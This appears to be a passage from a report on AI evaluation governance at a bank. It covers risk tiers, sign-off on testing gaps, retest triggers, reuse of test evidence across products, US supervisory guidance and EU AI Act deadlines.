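The total of 40 systems may be too low. An employee may have built an assistant that a whole department now uses, or a supplier may have added an AI feature to accounting software the bank bought years ago. If the bank has ten such systems and has tested none of them, the last figure drops from 30% to 24%. Invoices from AI suppliers and network traffic records are good places to look for such systems.

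### Sorting systems by risk

A plain percentage gives a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes the same weight as the card agent. Risk tiers correct this by requiring more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

*Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, explains how a bank might assign the tiers. It comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, and its title is the US government's new term for AI. The OCC suggests looking at the consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the system do by itself and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the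 law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data is.

The bank might set these requirements:

| Tier | Example | Evidence before release | Evidence after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Card agent | Own suite with repeated runs, a test of every forbidden action, outside review, small live trial | Daily checks against the database, monthly human review of a random sample |
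| Medium | Contract assistant | Own golden set, judge calibrated on contract answers, tests with ordinary employees' access rights | Lawyers grade a sample every quarter |
| Low | Meeting-title tool | Generic tests and a short trial by its owner | User reports, yearly check on what people use it for |

The contract assistant's tier is debatable. A wrong notice period can cost the bank a year's fees, which is more than it would lose on most stolen cards. The medium tier is defensible because employees can open the cited clause before they act. If the logs show that they have stopped doing so, that reason no longer applies and the assistant belongs in the high tier, even though its code has not changed.

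Tiers also change how the inventory looks. The same 40 systems might divide like this:

| Tier | Systems | In the harness | Own tests | Current version tested | Compared with production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 14 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Low | 20 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Only one of the six high-tier systems has evidence that extends to production. The easiest way to raise the headline figure is to connect the last three low-tier tools to the harness, which would take it from 90% to 97.5% but make the bank almost no safer. Work on the other five high-tier systems would not change the figure.

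Sorting systems one by one can miss a risk they share. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to also assess risk in aggregate, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail together. An LLM judge that grades many products is one such shared dependency.

### Who may accept a gap

No system will ever have all the evidence its tier requires, so somebody has to decide whether to run it anyway. The product team knows the system best but usually wants to launch. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the people who question such a decision need enough expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force a change. Standing is probably the easiest to forget, but a junior analyst without it can be ignored even when they are right.

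The bank could let a product's owner accept testing gaps in the low tier, but require a risk manager from outside the team to accept them in the medium tier and a senior executive in the high tier. Whoever accepts a gap should record what hasn't been tested, what limits the harm in the meantime and when the permission ends. For example, if the card agent has no test cases with customers abroad, an executive might allow its release for 60 days on condition that it hands every request from abroad to an employee.

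The Federal Reserve's guidance is similar for models that a bank urgently needs to use before validation is complete. The bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

A missing test is different from a known failure. If the card agent has already sent a card without checking identity, signing off on the release does not make it safe. Companies that approve some changes automatically based on test results, as many in VentureBeat's survey did or planned to, also need a named person to be responsible for whatever the tests don't cover.

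### Changes that call for new tests

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank assess each use case before deployment and again after any material change. The bank has to define "material" itself, and it helps to do so before it is under time pressure.

| Change | Example | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model | Full suite of every product that uses it, and a check of the judge on the new replies |
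| Prompt | A new sentence about delivery times | That product's full suite, because an edit can harm unrelated tasks |
| Tool | The order tool gains express delivery | Every case that uses the tool, and new cases in which someone tries to misuse the option |
| Data | The archive adds contracts in German | Search and answers on the new documents, and a review of the old agreed answers |
| User group | Branch managers get the contract assistant | A sample of their questions, their access rights and the risk tier |

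A new user group is the easiest change to miss. The first three changes usually go through a release pipeline, which can start the harness automatically, but an administrator may be able to give 400 branch managers access with one click. The administrator's form should therefore include a question about whether the inventory lists the new group.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a team makes 20 prompt edits in a year, and each lowers the card agent's pass rate by 0.3 points. No single comparison would detect a drop that small, but the total drop would be six points. The bank should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last fully validated one. It also needs an expiry date for each validation, since customers can change their behaviour while the system stays the same.

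The model that scores a system's outputs can change too. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, draws on the alliance's tests of whether language models steer home buyers by race. The alliance found that relying on a judge model was a serious operational risk, because a supplier can retire the model and break the whole evaluation. The bank could calibrate a second judge model in advance.

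### Borrowing evidence from another product

Testing 40 systems from scratch is expensive, and many of them share parts. Suppose the bank builds an agent that changes the phone number on a customer's account. It uses the card agent's language model, identity tool and instructions for checking identity. In the card agent's tests, none of 300 impostors obtained a card. The team would like to use that result as evidence that impostors can't change a phone number either, which follows only if five things are true:

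1. Both agents run the same versions of the model, the tool and the identity instructions.
2. The new agent's other instructions don't affect how it checks identity.
3. Impostors will try no harder to change a phone number than the test impostors tried to get a card.
4. The scorer can recognise a failure in the new agent's work.
5. The identity check is what stopped the impostors.

The run records can settle the first premise. The second needs at least a few tests, because a generic prompt change harmed unrelated tasks in Commey's experiment. The third is doubtful, because a thief who controls the phone number may receive the customer's security codes, which are worth more than one card. The fourth requires a new check, because the card agent's scorer checks for card orders.

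The argument fails at the fifth premise. Suppose the transcripts show that 30 of the 300 impostors passed the identity check but got no card because the card agent sends cards only to the address on file. The phone-number agent has no second barrier, so the same 30 would have succeeded there. The card result suggested that at most about 1% of impostors would succeed, but the rate for the phone-number agent is 10%.

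The old tests were still useful. If the harness had scored the identity check separately, it would have shown the 10% immediately, and that figure could carry over if the other premises held. Evidence about a shared component generally carries over better than evidence about a whole product, because fewer surrounding factors can account for the result.

A small test in the new setting can quickly show that an old score doesn't apply there, but it can't as easily show that the score does. Suppose the contract assistant answers 85% of questions about supplier agreements correctly, and the property department wants to use it for leases. If it gets 30 of 50 lease questions right, the plausible range for its accuracy on leases is about 46% to 72%, so the old score clearly doesn't apply. If it gets 42 right, the range is about 71% to 92%, which includes the old score but also a serious drop.

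### What US bank supervisors ask for

For 15 years, American banks based their model validation on SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance mentioned above. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validating a model (normally before its first use), comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it.

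But a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers neither the card agent nor the contract assistant. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a bank's general risk management must still cover such systems. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. Even for the systems it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

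The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 addresses the excluded systems. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, documentation and internal audit. According to Morrison Foerster, it creates no new requirements for banks, and the amount and independence of testing may depend on how material a system is. The OCC expects to revise it regularly.

Examiners can influence banks without binding rules, because a bank has a problem if it can't answer their questions about its card agent. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

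### Guidance on automated tests

NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, is the US guidance closest to what a harness does. NIST published a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but it seems not to have issued a final version. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST recommends such tests particularly where time, expertise or money is short, and states that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NIST's later TEVV-Athlon draft covers how to design a wider assessment.

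The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft in its July 2026 guidance and is more specific about the risk. It warns that an organisation that decides to automate its grading tends to favour qualities a machine can score over those it cares about. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate choice and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance leaves out adversarial testing, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents, so the bank could follow it fully and still not know whether the card agent is ready.

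NFHA and its co-signatories asked NIST to add stricter standards for high-stakes uses, including human review and monitoring after release. In NFHA's housing tests, people who read the raw output found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot with specialist testing firms. The pilot focused on finished applications and produced mainly practical advice. The advice was that companies should spend time deciding which risks matter in their setting, expect to build test data because suitable data rarely exists, and check the steps inside an application as well as its final output. It covers how to test but includes no failure rates that another company could compare with its own.

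### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American texts because it is law. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The bank's card agent and contract assistant are probably not in this category, but a system that scores loan applicants would be.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. A bank that builds such a system for its own use counts as the provider. The law firm Cobalt stresses that this post-market monitoring is a continuing duty and advises companies to prepare now.

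The dates have moved. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current position:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act's general rules | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
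| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The delayed standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development. Until they are ready, a bank has to work out for itself how accurate a credit-scoring system must be and defend its answer.

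### Fixed minimums or case-by-case judgement

Suppose a bank's directors require every system to score at least 95%. An auditor can check the rule in minutes, and a team with a deadline can't argue its way around it. The directors can see at a glance which systems fall short.

The next two releases show the problem with this rule. It allows the release of the card agent, which scores 96%, even though its failures include a dangerous one, sending two cards without an identity check. It blocks the contract assistant, which scores 93%, even though its failures are all harmless answers that are clumsy but correct. The rule also gives both teams a reason to tune their products to the test, which NFHA warns often happens with evaluation frameworks.

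Case-by-case judgement would handle both releases correctly, but two reviewers may reach different decisions on the same evidence, and a reviewer who has approved nine launches may find it awkward to refuse the tenth. The directors also could not easily tell whether the bank's standards had slipped over the year, because every decision would have its own reasons.

Hidden test data removes some of the incentive to tune a system to the test. NIST is starting a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first version has few datasets, so NIST warns against reading much into the early results. Because the programme tests models, the bank would have to keep its own hidden cases for testing its products.

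The EU's formula seems the better model for most of the bank's systems, because it fixes when the minimum scores are decided but not what they are. Each team proposes minimums that suit its product, someone outside the team approves them, and nobody changes them after seeing the results. A few rules, such as no card without an identity check, can apply to every product that handles cards. Reviewers can still grant exceptions, but the bank should count them. If nine of the last 30 releases went out below their minimums, either the minimums are wrong or the reviewers are too lenient, and the directors should find out which.
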